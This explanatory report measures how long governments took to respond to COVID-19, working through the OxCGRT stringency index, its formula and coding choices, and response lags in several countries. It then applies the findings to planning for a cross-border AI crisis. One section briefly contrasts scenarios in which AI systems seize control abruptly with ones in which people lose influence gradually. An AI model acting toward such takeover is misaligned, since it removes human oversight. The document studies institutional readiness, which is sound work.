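# How long governments took to respond to COVID-19, and what the differences between countries imply for a cross-border AI crisis

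## The first months of 2020 and why the response lag was measured

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the first known cases in December 2019, and by the end of March 2020 nearly 200 countries and territories had reported infections. In those months almost every government had to decide whether and when to close schools, ban gatherings and order people to stay at home. Their timing varied widely. Italy went into national lockdown on 9 March, after 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths. South Africa did so on 27 March, when it had 927 known cases and no officially recorded deaths.

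The response lag measures such differences as the number of days between a chosen starting event in a country, such as its first confirmed case, and a chosen policy threshold, such as a national school closure. Researchers can calculate it for most of the world because, from March 2020, teams of volunteers recorded which policies each government had in force each day.

### From the first reports to the word "pandemic"

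Two chronologies establish the main dates. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) published a timeline of its own activities. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response included another in *COVID-19* (2021), the result of a review that WHO's member states requested in May 2020.

| Date | Event | Days since 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin, and WHO learns of the outbreak | 0 |
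| 13 January 2020 | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China | 13 |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic | 71 |

News of the outbreak spread quickly. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about patients with unexplained pneumonia, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December. It alerted all governments on 5 January, and by 11 January anyone could download the virus's genetic sequence.

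Health authorities took longer to establish whether the virus passed from person to person. On 14 January WHO said limited transmission between people was possible, but also relayed the Chinese authorities' finding of "no clear evidence" for it. Chinese health experts confirmed on national television on 20 January that people were infecting each other. Wuhan shut down three days later, when China had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths.

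WHO's strongest alarm in 2020 was the "public health emergency of international concern", defined in the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among states. The Director-General declares one on the advice of a committee of experts. The committee split evenly when it met on 22 and 23 January. Several members wanted more information, and the rules had no intermediate level of warning. The committee agreed a week later, and the Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

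Most governments then did little. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two reasons: governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences remained uncertain, "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting. The Panel admitted that it was judging with hindsight, but the information was available at the time. On 4 February the Director-General told member states that they had a window of opportunity, with only 176 cases outside China.

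On 11 March, 41 days after the emergency declaration, the Director-General used the word "pandemic". The word had no legal force, since the Regulations as they stood in 2020 neither used nor defined it. PAHO (2020), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported him as saying that it did not change WHO's assessment of the threat. Yet a great many governments took concerted action only after he used it. The dates can't establish that they acted because of the word when the emergency declaration had not been enough, because the epidemic was also changing fast. The Director-General said the same day that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks (WHO, 2020).

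### Why a few days made a difference

A 13-fold rise in two weeks means that the count was doubling roughly every four days. The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity, such as the number of infections, doubles. If an outbreak starts with N₀ infections and has a doubling time of T days, then after t days it has

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

infections, as long as nothing slows it. The result is very sensitive to T. With a doubling time of six days, 100 infections become about 280 after nine days. With a doubling time of three days they become 800.

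Governments began by assuming that cases doubled every five to seven days, as most of the widely cited early estimates, based largely on Chinese data, had found. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated the doubling time from the early growth of confirmed cases across Europe, before restrictions took hold, and found an average of just under three days, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3. Because more testing can inflate case counts, they also looked at Italian hospital and intensive-care figures, which depend less on testing policy, and found that these doubled every two to three days. The British government's scientific advisers were still using a doubling time of five to six days when the team presented its result to them on 20 March. By the team's account, the shorter doubling time was key evidence in the decision to close pubs and restaurants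 that same day.

The second difficulty is that nobody sees infections as they happen. A case is confirmed only when a test shows the infection, and the test comes late. The patient in the Thai case of 13 January had flown from Wuhan to Bangkok on 8 January. A WHO statement, reproduced on the web page *Thailand*, dates the start of her illness to 5 January. Symptoms take about five days to appear on average, so she probably caught the virus around New Year's Eve, some two weeks before she was counted as a case. Thailand's first locally transmitted case was reported on 31 January, according to Exemplars in Global Health, after 14 more cases in travellers from China.

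Where health services tested mainly people sick enough for hospital, as Britain did from 13 March, the delay between infection and a recorded case had two main parts: the incubation period, and the days between first symptoms and admission. Pellis and colleagues found that the two averages added up to at least nine days in every place they studied except Singapore. Cases could double three times in nine days, so a government was acting on a count about eight times too low, and it would see no effect from its decision for more than a week. After Britain's first national measure, advice to self-isolate with symptoms, daily cases kept climbing at the old rate for nine days. Italy's did much the same after it closed its schools on 5 March. Deaths lag further because people who die have usually been ill for some time, so a government that waits for its first death lets cases double several more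 times.

*Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* uses a simulation to examine how much damage late information alone causes. The simulation starts from 100 exposed people and adjusts restrictions to the reported numbers. When those numbers were two days old instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower, and restrictions were slightly lower on average. Real governments also hesitate before acting, which adds to the delay in the data.

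Even the formal rules for raising an alarm look slow on this scale. The International Health Regulations give a national authority 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO. Those 72 hours were one doubling time in Europe in March 2020. According to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021), the Panel had made a similar complaint in an interim report: the alert may have been fast by the standards of earlier outbreaks, "but viruses move in minutes and hours, rather than in days and weeks."

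The response lag is usually measured from a country's first confirmed case or first death, and the dates of both depend on testing as well as on the virus. A country that tests little finds its first case late, which makes its government's response look faster than it was.

### What the trackers recorded

Containment measures are rules that reduce contact between people, such as school and workplace closures, bans on gatherings, cancelled events, stay-at-home orders, suspended public transport and travel limits. They do not include testing, contact tracing or masks. A lag measured to the first strict closure therefore leaves out some early responses. Thailand, for example, had rapid response teams isolating patients and tracing their contacts from early on.

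(The Panel uses "containment" more broadly, for a whole strategy of keeping the virus out or stamping it out.)

Most research on the response lag uses the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (OxCGRT), a database in which people log the measures each government has in force on each day. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first contributors, in March 2020, were mostly postgraduate students at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. About 400 people eventually contributed, working in 88 languages from press releases, official briefings and news reports. The data cover more than 180 countries and begin on 1 January 2020, so contributors reconstructed the first two months after the fact.

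Other groups built trackers at about the same time. CoronaNet covers 195 countries, and the Complexity Science Hub's COVID-19 Control Strategies List covers 56, 33 of them European. Both have one entry per policy, while OxCGRT has one per country per day, which makes it easier to match with daily cases and deaths. OxCGRT also combines its entries into a stringency index from 0 to 100, the average of nine indicators, eight for closure and containment and one for public information campaigns.

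The Oxford coders recorded the day a policy took effect rather than the day it was announced. They did not record whether the police enforced it or people obeyed it. A response lag calculated from these data therefore measures how long a government took to put a rule in place, but not how long the rule took to change people's behaviour.

### Why people who study AI risk care about the record

People who write about AI catastrophes tend to sort them by speed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older accounts, in which AI systems seize control abruptly, with newer ones in which people lose influence gradually. The definition of "fast" is partly a matter of taste. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence "fast" if it takes minutes to days and "moderate" if it takes months or years.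 *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) extends "fast" to a couple of weeks and calls months to years "slow". In practice, the exact duration matters less than whether somebody with authority can act before the damage is complete. A failure that unfolds over six weeks gives the engineers in a data centre plenty of time, but it is sudden for a government that needs ten weeks to act. Whether an AI failure counts as sudden therefore depends on how fast institutions react, and COVID-19 is a rare case in which nearly all governments faced the same threat at the same time and left a dated record of when each of them acted.

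Single governments have sometimes responded far more quickly to other crises. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) collects some examples. On 11 September 2001, the US aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane's impact. Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest to Chernobyl 36 hours after the accident began, and the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours into the Three Mile Island accident. Singapore began to quarantine people within a month of its first SARS case in 2003. These examples show how quickly a government can act, but the pandemic is a much better source on how much governments differ when the same problem reaches all of them. Even so, the 180 national responses were not fully independent. Hale and colleagues found that most governments tightened restrictions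 sharply within the same two weeks in mid-March, often before their country's tenth death, which suggests that they were watching each other.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna was pessimistic about how institutions would handle a gradual arrival of powerful AI. It ought to be easier to manage than a sudden one, because institutions could learn from smaller failures, heed warnings and agree in time that they had a problem. She argued that COVID-19 offered the same chances and most institutions wasted them. Western countries had at least a month's notice but mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. She called the argument fairly speculative, and later added that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant, so practice may help.

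A two-month response lag is less worrying if an AI problem takes years to build up, because institutions would have time to spare, provided that something made them start. But Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some incidents could move too fast for human decision-making, and in those cases the number of weeks a government takes would hardly matter. The pandemic record is most useful for crises that develop at speeds between these extremes.

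Getting from that record to a judgement about AI raises these questions, in this order:

1. How can anyone score government policy day by day?
2. Which starting event and policy threshold should the count use, and how long are the lags that result?
3. How can researchers compare countries fairly when some never reached the threshold?
4. Do democracy, bureaucracy or party politics explain who was slow?
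5. How far did governments copy one another?
6. Do the numbers agree with what fast and slow governments actually did?
7. What did a day of delay cost?
8. How long have governments taken to react to AI incidents that crossed borders?
9. What can planners take from the COVID-19 lag for a cross-border AI crisis, that is, a harmful event that AI systems cause or carry out, that hits several countries at once and that no single government can end alone?

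## Scoring government policy day by day

A response lag ends on the day a government's policies reach a chosen level, so measuring it requires rating those policies for each day. For OxCGRT's stringency index, a volunteer rates each of nine kinds of measure on a short scale. A formula converts each rating into a score from 0 to 100, and the index is the average of the nine scores.

### The nine scales

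The table gives the scales from the November 2020 version of *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2020), a working paper that the Oxford team kept revising until 2023. The table omits level 0, which always means no measure.

| Indicator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Recommend closing, or open with major changes | Close some types or year groups | Close all | – |
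| Workplaces | Recommend closing or working from home | Require it for some sectors | Require it for all but essential work | – |
| Public events | Recommend cancelling | Require cancelling | – | – |
| Gatherings | Limit above 1,000 people | Limit of 101 to 1,000 | Limit of 11 to 100 | Limit of 10 or fewer |
| Public transport | Recommend closing, or cut services heavily | Close, or bar most people from using it | – | – |
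| Staying at home | Recommend | Require, except for exercise, shopping and essential trips | Require, with minimal exceptions | – |
| Internal movement | Recommend not travelling between regions | Restrict travel | – | – |
| International travel | Screen arrivals | Quarantine arrivals from high-risk regions | Ban arrivals from some regions | Ban all arrivals or close the border |
| Information campaign | Officials urge caution | Coordinated public campaign | – | – |

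Level 1 is mostly advice, which the coders recorded alongside laws and executive orders. This matters for studies that use a low policy threshold, because a government could score about 42 without ordering its residents to do anything. It would reach that score by recommending every measure that has a "recommend" level, screening travellers at the border and running a national information campaign.

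The scales are also coarse. Hale and colleagues point out that France and Britain both scored 2 for stay-at-home rules in spring 2020, although French residents had to submit a form before leaving home and British residents did not. Coding workplace closures took more judgement, because governments closed different kinds of business and the coders had to decide which level fitted best.

Eight of the nine indicators, all except international travel, also have a flag for geographic scope. Coders enter 1 if the policy applies throughout the country ("general") and 0 if it applies only in some areas ("targeted").

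### From a level to a score

The sub-score of an indicator on a given day is

I = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

where

- v is the level the coder recorded for that day,
- N is the highest level on that indicator's scale,
- F is 1 if the indicator has a flag and 0 if it has none,
- f is the flag itself, 1 for a general policy and 0 for a targeted one.

For a general policy, F − f is 0, so the sub-score is v as a percentage of N. For a targeted policy, F − f is 1, so the formula subtracts half a level from v. An indicator at level 0 has no flag value, and its sub-score is 0.

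(The main text of the working paper has the half-level coming off general policies, which is the wrong way round. The slip is in the 2020 edition and still in the last one, by Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2023). The formula and the worked example in the paper's appendix have it right.)

On a given day, a hypothetical country has closed all its schools and, in part of the country, some sectors of the economy. It has cancelled public events, limited gatherings to somewhere between 11 and 100 people, and advised everyone to stay at home. It advises people in one region not to travel to others. It bans arrivals from some countries and has a national information campaign. Trains and buses run normally.

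| Indicator | v | N | Scope | Calculation | Sub-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 3 | 3 | General | 100 × 3 / 3 | 100.0 |
| Workplaces | 2 | 3 | Targeted | 100 × 1.5 / 3 | 50.0 |
| Public events | 2 | 2 | General | 100 × 2 / 2 | 100.0 |
| Gatherings | 3 | 4 | General | 100 × 3 / 4 | 75.0 |
| Public transport | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 0.0 |
| Staying at home | 1 | 3 | General | 100 × 1 / 3 | 33.3 |
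| Internal movement | 1 | 2 | Targeted | 100 × 0.5 / 2 | 25.0 |
| International travel | 3 | 4 | No flag | 100 × 3 / 4 | 75.0 |
| Information campaign | 2 | 2 | General | 100 × 2 / 2 | 100.0 |

The sub-scores add up to 558.3. Divided by nine, that gives a stringency index of 62.0.

Since the index is a plain average, each indicator can contribute at most 11.1 points. A national information campaign is therefore worth as much as confining the whole population to their homes with minimal exceptions. The value of one level also depends on how many levels the scale has. It is 5.6 points on a two-level scale such as public events, but only 2.8 on a four-level scale such as gatherings. Hale and colleagues chose equal weights for transparency, and they call the choice a strong assumption that won't suit every use.

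Suppose the invented country now goes into a nationwide lockdown. It closes all but essential workplaces, orders people to stay at home except for exercise, shopping and essential trips, and restricts travel between regions. If its other policies stay the same, the index rises to 79.6. If the government then lowers the limit on gatherings to ten people, the index reaches 82.4. Hale and colleagues warn users not to read much into single-digit changes in the index, which may reflect only a slight difference in geographic coverage. But a study that used a stringency index above 80 as its policy threshold would date this country's response to the new limit on gatherings, a change of 2.8 points, however many days after the lockdown it came.

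### Coding choices that change the lag

The coders entered each policy from the day it took effect. If a government announced on a Monday that schools would close the following Monday, its response lag is therefore a week longer than it would be if counted to the announcement. Infections would grow about fivefold in that week at the three-day doubling time that Pellis and colleagues found in Europe, so the date in force is the right one for studying the epidemic. It is less suitable for judging how fast a government decided, because a government that decides late and acts at once looks the same on the index as one that decides a week earlier and gives a week's notice.

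The second choice was to record the stricter policy when a country had both a general and a targeted one in force. One region can therefore set the score of a large country. For example, a single region might impose the strictest level of every domestic closure measure while the national government bans arrivals from some countries and runs an information campaign. The seven domestic indicators each lose half a level for being targeted, but the index still comes to 81.9. That is higher than the 79.6 of the nationwide lockdown above, although most of the population may be living as usual. Hale and colleagues argue that the rule helps in studying the spread of the disease, because strict local measures tend to be where the outbreak is. They concede that it makes the data worse at describing a whole country.

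For federal countries, the main dataset combines the policies of all levels of government, so an early date for the United States may reflect a state governor's decision rather than the president's. OxCGRT has separate records for American and Brazilian states, and Hale and colleagues also list series for the two countries that contain only the federal government's own measures. Researchers need these federal series to measure how fast Washington or Brasília acted, but a weighted average of the states better captures the experience of an average resident.

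If one of the nine indicators is missing, the team scores it as zero, and if two or more are missing, it publishes no stringency index for that day. In the working paper's example, the workplace entry is missing and the index is 43.98. Averaging the other eight indicators would have given 49.5. The team chose zero to avoid generalising from thin information, and acknowledged that this "punishes" countries with poorer records. In a study of lags, the penalty is a later date for crossing the threshold, or no date. Scarce testing causes an error in the opposite direction, but there's no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

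The index doesn't record enforcement or compliance, so a strict rule scores the same whether or not people follow it. Phone data offer some reassurance. Hale and colleagues compared the index with Google's records of people's movements from February to October 2020 and found that when a country's index rose, people there tended to spend more time at home and make fewer trips to shops, stations and workplaces. They present this only as an association. Whatever prompts a government to tighten its rules may also frighten people into staying at home, regardless of the rules. An average across many countries also can't show that a given score meant the same thing in each.

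### How reliable the scores are

New volunteers completed a tutorial and a short test, then attended weekly meetings about difficult cases. A second person was meant to check every entry against its source. Hale and colleagues report that by the end of 2020, 84.79% of all data points had never changed, and reviewers had referred only 0.41% for adjudication. The other 15% or so included changes made because the coding scheme was revised as well as corrections of mistakes, so the error rate was lower than that.

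However, an entry that was never changed was not necessarily checked. Volunteers entered about 1.2 million data points between June and December 2020. In that period reviewers examined or changed some 320,000, roughly a quarter, and confirmed 51% of these without edits. The reviewers may have started with doubtful entries, in which case the rest would be more accurate than the 51% suggests, but the figures don't show whether they did. The share of entries that needed no revision was also higher from June onwards, at 87.45%, which implies that the entries for the first months, which determine a response lag, were less stable.

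The team also tested whether giving the policies equal weight distorted the index. It used item response theory, a method from education research that estimates a pupil's ability from answers to test questions. The team applied it to estimate each government's overall strictness from its policies. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the simple average, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the weighting makes little difference to the general picture. Both versions use the same policies, so the test can't show whether the index leaves out something important. The two versions could also still cross 80 on different days, despite the high correlation over thousands of country-days.

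None of these checks deals with dates in particular, and there is some reason to doubt the dates. *Harmonizing government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to merge eight policy datasets, including OxCGRT, and reports wrong start dates in all eight. Many governments kept a web page of current rules without stating when each rule had begun, and some coders entered the day they had looked at the page. Records were worst where the state was weak. Some governments announced rules by radio, in local bulletins or through town criers, and press reports of the timing could conflict. The paper doesn't estimate how many dates were wrong or by how much, so a difference of a day or two between two countries deserves little trust unless somebody has checked the original sources.

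### Where testing and tracing appear

Some of the governments that did well early on relied heavily on testing and contact tracing, which the stringency index leaves out. In *A structured open dataset of government interventions in response to COVID-19*, Desvars-Larrive, Dervic and colleagues (2020) attribute Hong Kong's and Taiwan's early success to tracing and extensive testing as well as strict distancing. The index omits testing and tracing because it is meant to describe how far governments restricted ordinary life. Finding infected people early through tracing may make such restrictions unnecessary.

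In November 2020, OxCGRT's broader containment and health index consisted of the same nine indicators plus testing, contact tracing and face coverings. Testing has three levels, up to open testing for people without symptoms, and contact tracing has two, up to tracing for every identified case. If the invented country from the table had no policy on testing, tracing or face coverings, its containment and health index would be 46.5. If it then introduced open testing and full tracing, that index would rise to 63.2, while its stringency index would stay at 62.0.

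The broader index only partly solves the problem. A government with the highest possible scores for testing, tracing, face coverings and information, but no closures or travel rules, would get 33. It would never reach 50, the score Hale and colleagues used to show how governments' responses clustered in mid-March. For a response that began with tracing, the first day the tracing indicator reached level 2 is a better start date than one based on the indices.

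The broader index also gained indicators for vaccination policy and the protection of elderly people, bringing the total to 14 by August 2022, in a later edition of *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* by Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2022). No country had a vaccine to offer in March 2020, so every country scores zero on the vaccination indicator for that month. With the longer list, the invented country with full testing and tracing would drop from 63.2 to 54.2 with no change in its policies, assuming it had no special rules for the elderly. The stringency index has used the same nine indicators since the team replaced a seven-part version in April 2020. This consistency is one good reason to use it for the first wave.

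This is an example of a broader risk that Hale and colleagues describe in the 2023 edition. If an index omits something correlated with the outcome under study, the results will be biased. A study relating stringency to deaths, for instance, could credit closures with lives that testing saved, or make a government that needed fewer closures look careless.

### When to use CoronaNet or the Complexity Science Hub list

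An index is a poor tool for dating a particular government decision. *COVID-19 Government Response Event Dataset (CoronaNet v1.0)* (Cheng, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) introduced CoronaNet, which records the level of government behind each policy, the people and area it covered, whether it was mandatory, and when it applied. CoronaNet also covers declarations of emergency and the body responsible for enforcement, neither of which OxCGRT records. These details make CoronaNet the better choice for dating the first binding order of a certain kind or separating national decisions from regional ones.

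CoronaNet's coders categorized each policy from the point of view of the government that made it. If California forbade its residents to leave the state, they would record an external border restriction, because the rule concerns California's own border. OxCGRT's coders would record the same rule as a restriction on internal movement, because it applies within the United States. Searching both datasets for the first "internal" restriction could therefore give two different dates.

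CoronaNet's own index is less suitable for a fixed threshold because it adjusts for what other countries are doing. A government that adopts a policy after most others already have gains little. Hale and colleagues give the example of primary schools, which both the United States and Nigeria closed in March 2020. The United States closed them a few weeks earlier and scored a full standard deviation higher. The CoronaNet index and OxCGRT's broadest index largely agree on when a country tightened its rules (the average correlation within a country is 0.85), but they agree much less on how strict it was compared with others (the correlation between countries is only 0.275).

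Each team has compared the trackers in its own favour. Cheng and colleagues, who run CoronaNet, criticise OxCGRT for losing track of when individual policies ended. Only about 4% of its policies seemed to lack an end date at first, but the share rose to 39% once research assistants checked them individually. The dates are lost because of how OxCGRT's scale works. If a government lifts a travel ban on one country and imposes one on another, the level stays at 3 and the end of the first ban isn't recorded. That is a serious flaw for studying how long policies lasted, but it hardly affects a count that stops when a threshold is first reached.

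CoronaNet has published more about the consistency of its coding. Its team gave a tenth of its sources to three coders each, and Cheng and colleagues report that the coders agreed on the type of policy about 82% of the time in the first round. Agreement was 94% for schools and 86% for lockdowns, but 53% for testing and 23% for health monitoring. Closures are evidently much easier to classify than public health work, so lags for closures are probably more trustworthy. CoronaNet is also far from complete. About 83% of the records the team had checked from other trackers had no counterpart in CoronaNet, although many of those fell outside its definition of a policy.

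The Complexity Science Hub list is smaller and more detailed. In July 2020 it had 6,068 entries, and only three of the countries it covered were in Africa. Its coders described each measure at four levels, from eight broad themes down to more than 2,000 specific codes. One theme is finding cases and tracing contacts, so the list can help date the early public health work that the stringency index misses. The coders recorded the date a measure took effect. If they couldn't find it, they used the announcement date and noted this in a comment, so users can exclude those entries. Some descriptions are too vague to use. One entry's full description is that people returning from ski holidays should take special care, and the link to its source is dead. Cheng and colleagues gave up on merging the list with CoronaNet because they expected less than half of it to be usable.

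OxCGRT is the natural choice for comparing most of the world's governments against one fixed level of restriction. CoronaNet is better for finding out when a specific decision was made and who made it. The Complexity Science Hub list is most useful for studying European countries in the first wave when the study needs to separate similar measures, such as different kinds of travel restriction.

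## Choosing the starting event and the threshold, and the lags that result

The British government took two, 45 or 52 days to respond to COVID-19, depending on the definition, and each figure is correct under its own definition. Cross, Ng and Scuffham (2020), in *Trading Health for Wealth*, got two days by counting from Britain's first confirmed case to the first day with a stringency index above zero. Germany's ifo Institute reported 45 days in *Public Discussion Drives Policy Responses to Pandemic* (2020). Day 45 was 16 March, when the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel, so the institute was evidently counting to the first measures that kept people apart. The national lockdown began on day 52.

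In symbols, the response lag is

L = t_P − t_S

where t_S is the date of the starting event and t_P is the first day on which policy reaches the threshold. An error of a week in either date changes the lag by a week.

### Where to start counting

The first confirmed case is the most common starting event. Nearly every country has one, its date is public, and from that day a government can't claim that the virus is only a problem for other countries. But weak testing delays the first confirmed case, which makes the response look faster than it was.

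This error is systematic. *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the dates of countries' first cases and school closures with their pre-pandemic scores for epidemic preparedness. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher reported their first case at a 37% higher daily rate and closed their schools at a 36% lower one. Both differences lengthen a well-prepared country's lag, but the earlier first case doesn't reflect slow policy.

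A country's first recorded case also may not lead to an outbreak, for example if doctors immediately isolate two infected tourists. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) counted 23 days between the first and the hundredth recorded case in China and Italy, 7 in Iran, and 30 to 40 in Western Europe and the other Asian countries. The interval was longer in North America and Russia.

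Even the identity of the first case is open to dispute. *To lockdown or not to lockdown* (Secco and Conte, 2022) dates Britain's to 28 February, when the authorities announced the first infection caught inside the country. The first two positive tests had come four weeks earlier. Counted from 28 February, the British lockdown came after 24 days instead of 52. Cross and colleagues give China a lag of 49 days, but their figures put its first measure at about 5 January, so the count must start in mid-November 2019, before doctors in Wuhan had noticed anything unusual. The starting case must have been identified in hindsight, so no government could have responded to it at the time.

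The first death is harder to overlook than a first mild case, which is why Siedschlag and Yan (2020), in *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used it to cross-check their results. Identifying it still depends on someone testing the patient. It also comes late, and in most of the 124 countries they studied, the government had already imposed some domestic restriction by then. In a small country, the date of the first death also depends heavily on chance.

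Starting from a larger number of cases avoids false starts. Ginzburg, Barasche-Berdah and colleagues (2023), in *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, started from a country's hundredth local case. Other studies adjust for population, because a hundred cases are a much larger share of Iceland's population than of India's. An OECD study, which The National reported in *How Britain was 20 days slower than Europe to halt Covid wave*, timed closures against the day a country reached ten deaths per million people. The economist Toni Timoner argues that adjusting for population matters little at the very start, when an outbreak is confined to one city or region whatever the size of the country.

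The drawback of a higher threshold is that a government may act before its country reaches it, or the country may never reach it. New Zealand recorded 22 deaths in its first wave, fewer than five per million, so under the OECD study's definition its count never starts. Britain would get a negative lag. According to the New Statesman, it had 360 deaths, a little over five per million, when the prime minister announced the lockdown on 23 March.

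The last option is a date common to all countries, such as 31 December, when WHO learned of the outbreak, or 30 January, when it declared an international emergency. A common date doesn't depend on testing. Counting from it also includes the weeks in which a government could watch other countries and prepare, which a count from the first local case leaves out. But it treats a country with no infections as already late.

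### Where to stop

The easiest threshold to reach is the first measure of any kind, usually recorded as an index above zero. Cross and colleagues found that China and the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached it on average 31 days after 1 January, many before their first case. Because a poster campaign or an airport health check is enough to lift the index above zero, this threshold shows when a government began to pay attention but gives very little indication of when it was willing to take disruptive measures.

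School closures are more informative. They are disruptive and easy to recognise, and almost every country used them, including 47 of the 50 in Ginzburg and colleagues' sample, which counted primary schools. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a national closure. French authorities closed the first schools in one area on 7 March, and the government closed the rest on 16 March. The United States, Russia and Australia never closed their schools by a single national decision, so Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues' main analysis treats these countries as not having closed schools at all. For four federal countries, Ginzburg and colleagues used the most populous state or province instead, so California represents the United States.

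Using a national lockdown as the threshold leaves out many rich countries, even though it is the measure most people have in mind when they call a government slow. Eighteen of the 38 OECD members in Ginzburg and colleagues' study never had one in the first half of 2020, including Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea.

A fixed index value such as 80 lets governments reach the same strictness by different routes, but it too leaves countries out. In Cross and colleagues' data, which run to early July 2020, the index peaked at 76 in Britain and Australia, 73 in the United States, 60 in Finland, 47 in Japan and 46 in Sweden. The invented country in the previous section scored 79.6 under a nationwide lockdown, so a real country in lockdown could easily fall just short of 80. A lower threshold leaves out fewer countries, but Medical Xpress (2021) reported that seven had still never passed 50 after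 a year of the pandemic.

Siedschlag and Yan solved this by using each country's own maximum, which every country reaches by definition, on OxCGRT's broadest index, which also covers health and economic measures. The maximum most often came 30 to 40 days after the first case and 20 to 30 days after the first death. But this threshold means something different in each country, since the maximum was close to 100 in some and around 60 in others. A government with a lower maximum also reaches it sooner. Of the nine countries that Cross and colleagues examined closely, Sweden moved fastest from its first measure to its maximum stringency, taking 26 days, while Norway and Britain each took 53.

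A country's maximum may also reflect a late adjustment that mattered little. Colombia took 97 days to reach its maximum, although it had acted 46 days before its first case. Canada was at its maximum for only three days of the half-year.

The choice among these thresholds can change the measured lag by more than three weeks. *Back to basics*, a study of 54 European countries and territories, measured the time from each government's cancellation of public events to its other steps. The median gap was one day for closing schools and restricting gatherings, five days for travel restrictions, seven for a partial lockdown and 24 for a full one.

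Finally, the lag can end on the day a government made a decision or the day the decision took effect. Secco and Conte warn that public sources mix the two, sometimes for the same event. South Korea announced on 23 February that its schools would stay shut after the holidays, but term was not due to start until 2 March. The lag from its first case is 34 days to the announcement and 42 to the first missed day of school.

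### Negative and missing lags

A government that acts before the starting event has a negative lag. Negative lags are valid measurements, and the 14 countries that closed their schools before reporting a case, such as El Salvador, Malawi and Laos, are among the most interesting cases. But statistical methods often can't use negative lags. Siedschlag and Yan's model accepts only positive durations, so they didn't analyse the time from first death to first restriction, because that would have excluded most countries. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues name the 14 countries that closed schools early, but their table gives zero as the shortest lag.

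A lag is negative when a government acts before the starting event, and losing the minus sign distorts the average. *What determines governments' response time to COVID-19?* (De Simone and Mourao, 2021) reports the mean number of days to the first restriction on movement within the country as 20.0 from the first case (range −18 to 75, 137 countries) and 19.2 from the first death (range 0 to 61, 136 countries). The restriction is the same in both counts and the samples are nearly identical, so if both means were right, the average country would have had its first death less than a day after its first case. The most likely explanation is that the second count lost its minus signs, so that a government that acted 19 days before its first death was counted as acting 19 days after it, which leaves only the mean from the first case usable.

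Countries that never reach the threshold are a worse problem, because they have no lag to average. Leaving them out removes the least strict governments and makes the average response look faster. Using the last day of the data as their date treats them as if they reached the threshold that day. Ginzburg and colleagues left them out of their medians but kept them in a time-to-event model, which can account for a country not having reached the threshold by 30 June. The next section explains how.

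### South Korea, Italy, the United Kingdom and New Zealand

Four countries are enough to show how much the lag depends on the definition. The school row gives the first school day that pupils across the country stayed at home. The stay-at-home row gives the evening the order was issued or came into force, so the first full day under it was the next day.

| | South Korea | Italy | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
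|---|---|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 31 January | 31 January | 28 February |
| First reported death | 20 February | 21 February | 5 March | 29 March |
| Schools closed nationwide | 2 March | 5 March | 23 March | 24 March |
| National stay-at-home order | None | 9 March | 23 March | 25 March |

Sources differ by a day or so on several of these dates. Italy's prime minister announced the first two cases late on 30 January, and case databases generally record them on the 31st. Secco and Conte date the first British death to 6 March and the school closures to Friday 20 March, the last day of lessons. The lockdown dates for Italy and Britain agree with those in *A cross-country comparison of Covid-19 containment measures and their effects on the epidemic curves*.

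The table below gives the lags in days, including a count from WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January.

| From | To | South Korea | Italy | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | School closure | 42 | 34 | 52 | 25 |
| First death | School closure | 11 | 13 | 18 | −5 |
| 30 January | School closure | 32 | 35 | 53 | 54 |
| First case | Stay-at-home order | – | 38 | 52 | 26 |
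| First death | Stay-at-home order | – | 17 | 18 | −4 |
| 30 January | Stay-at-home order | – | 39 | 53 | 55 |

New Zealand is the fastest of the four when the count starts from a local event and the slowest when it starts from the emergency declaration on 30 January. Its first case came four weeks after the declaration. Starting from the first case leaves those four weeks out of the lag, while starting from 30 January includes them without allowing for how little virus the country had.

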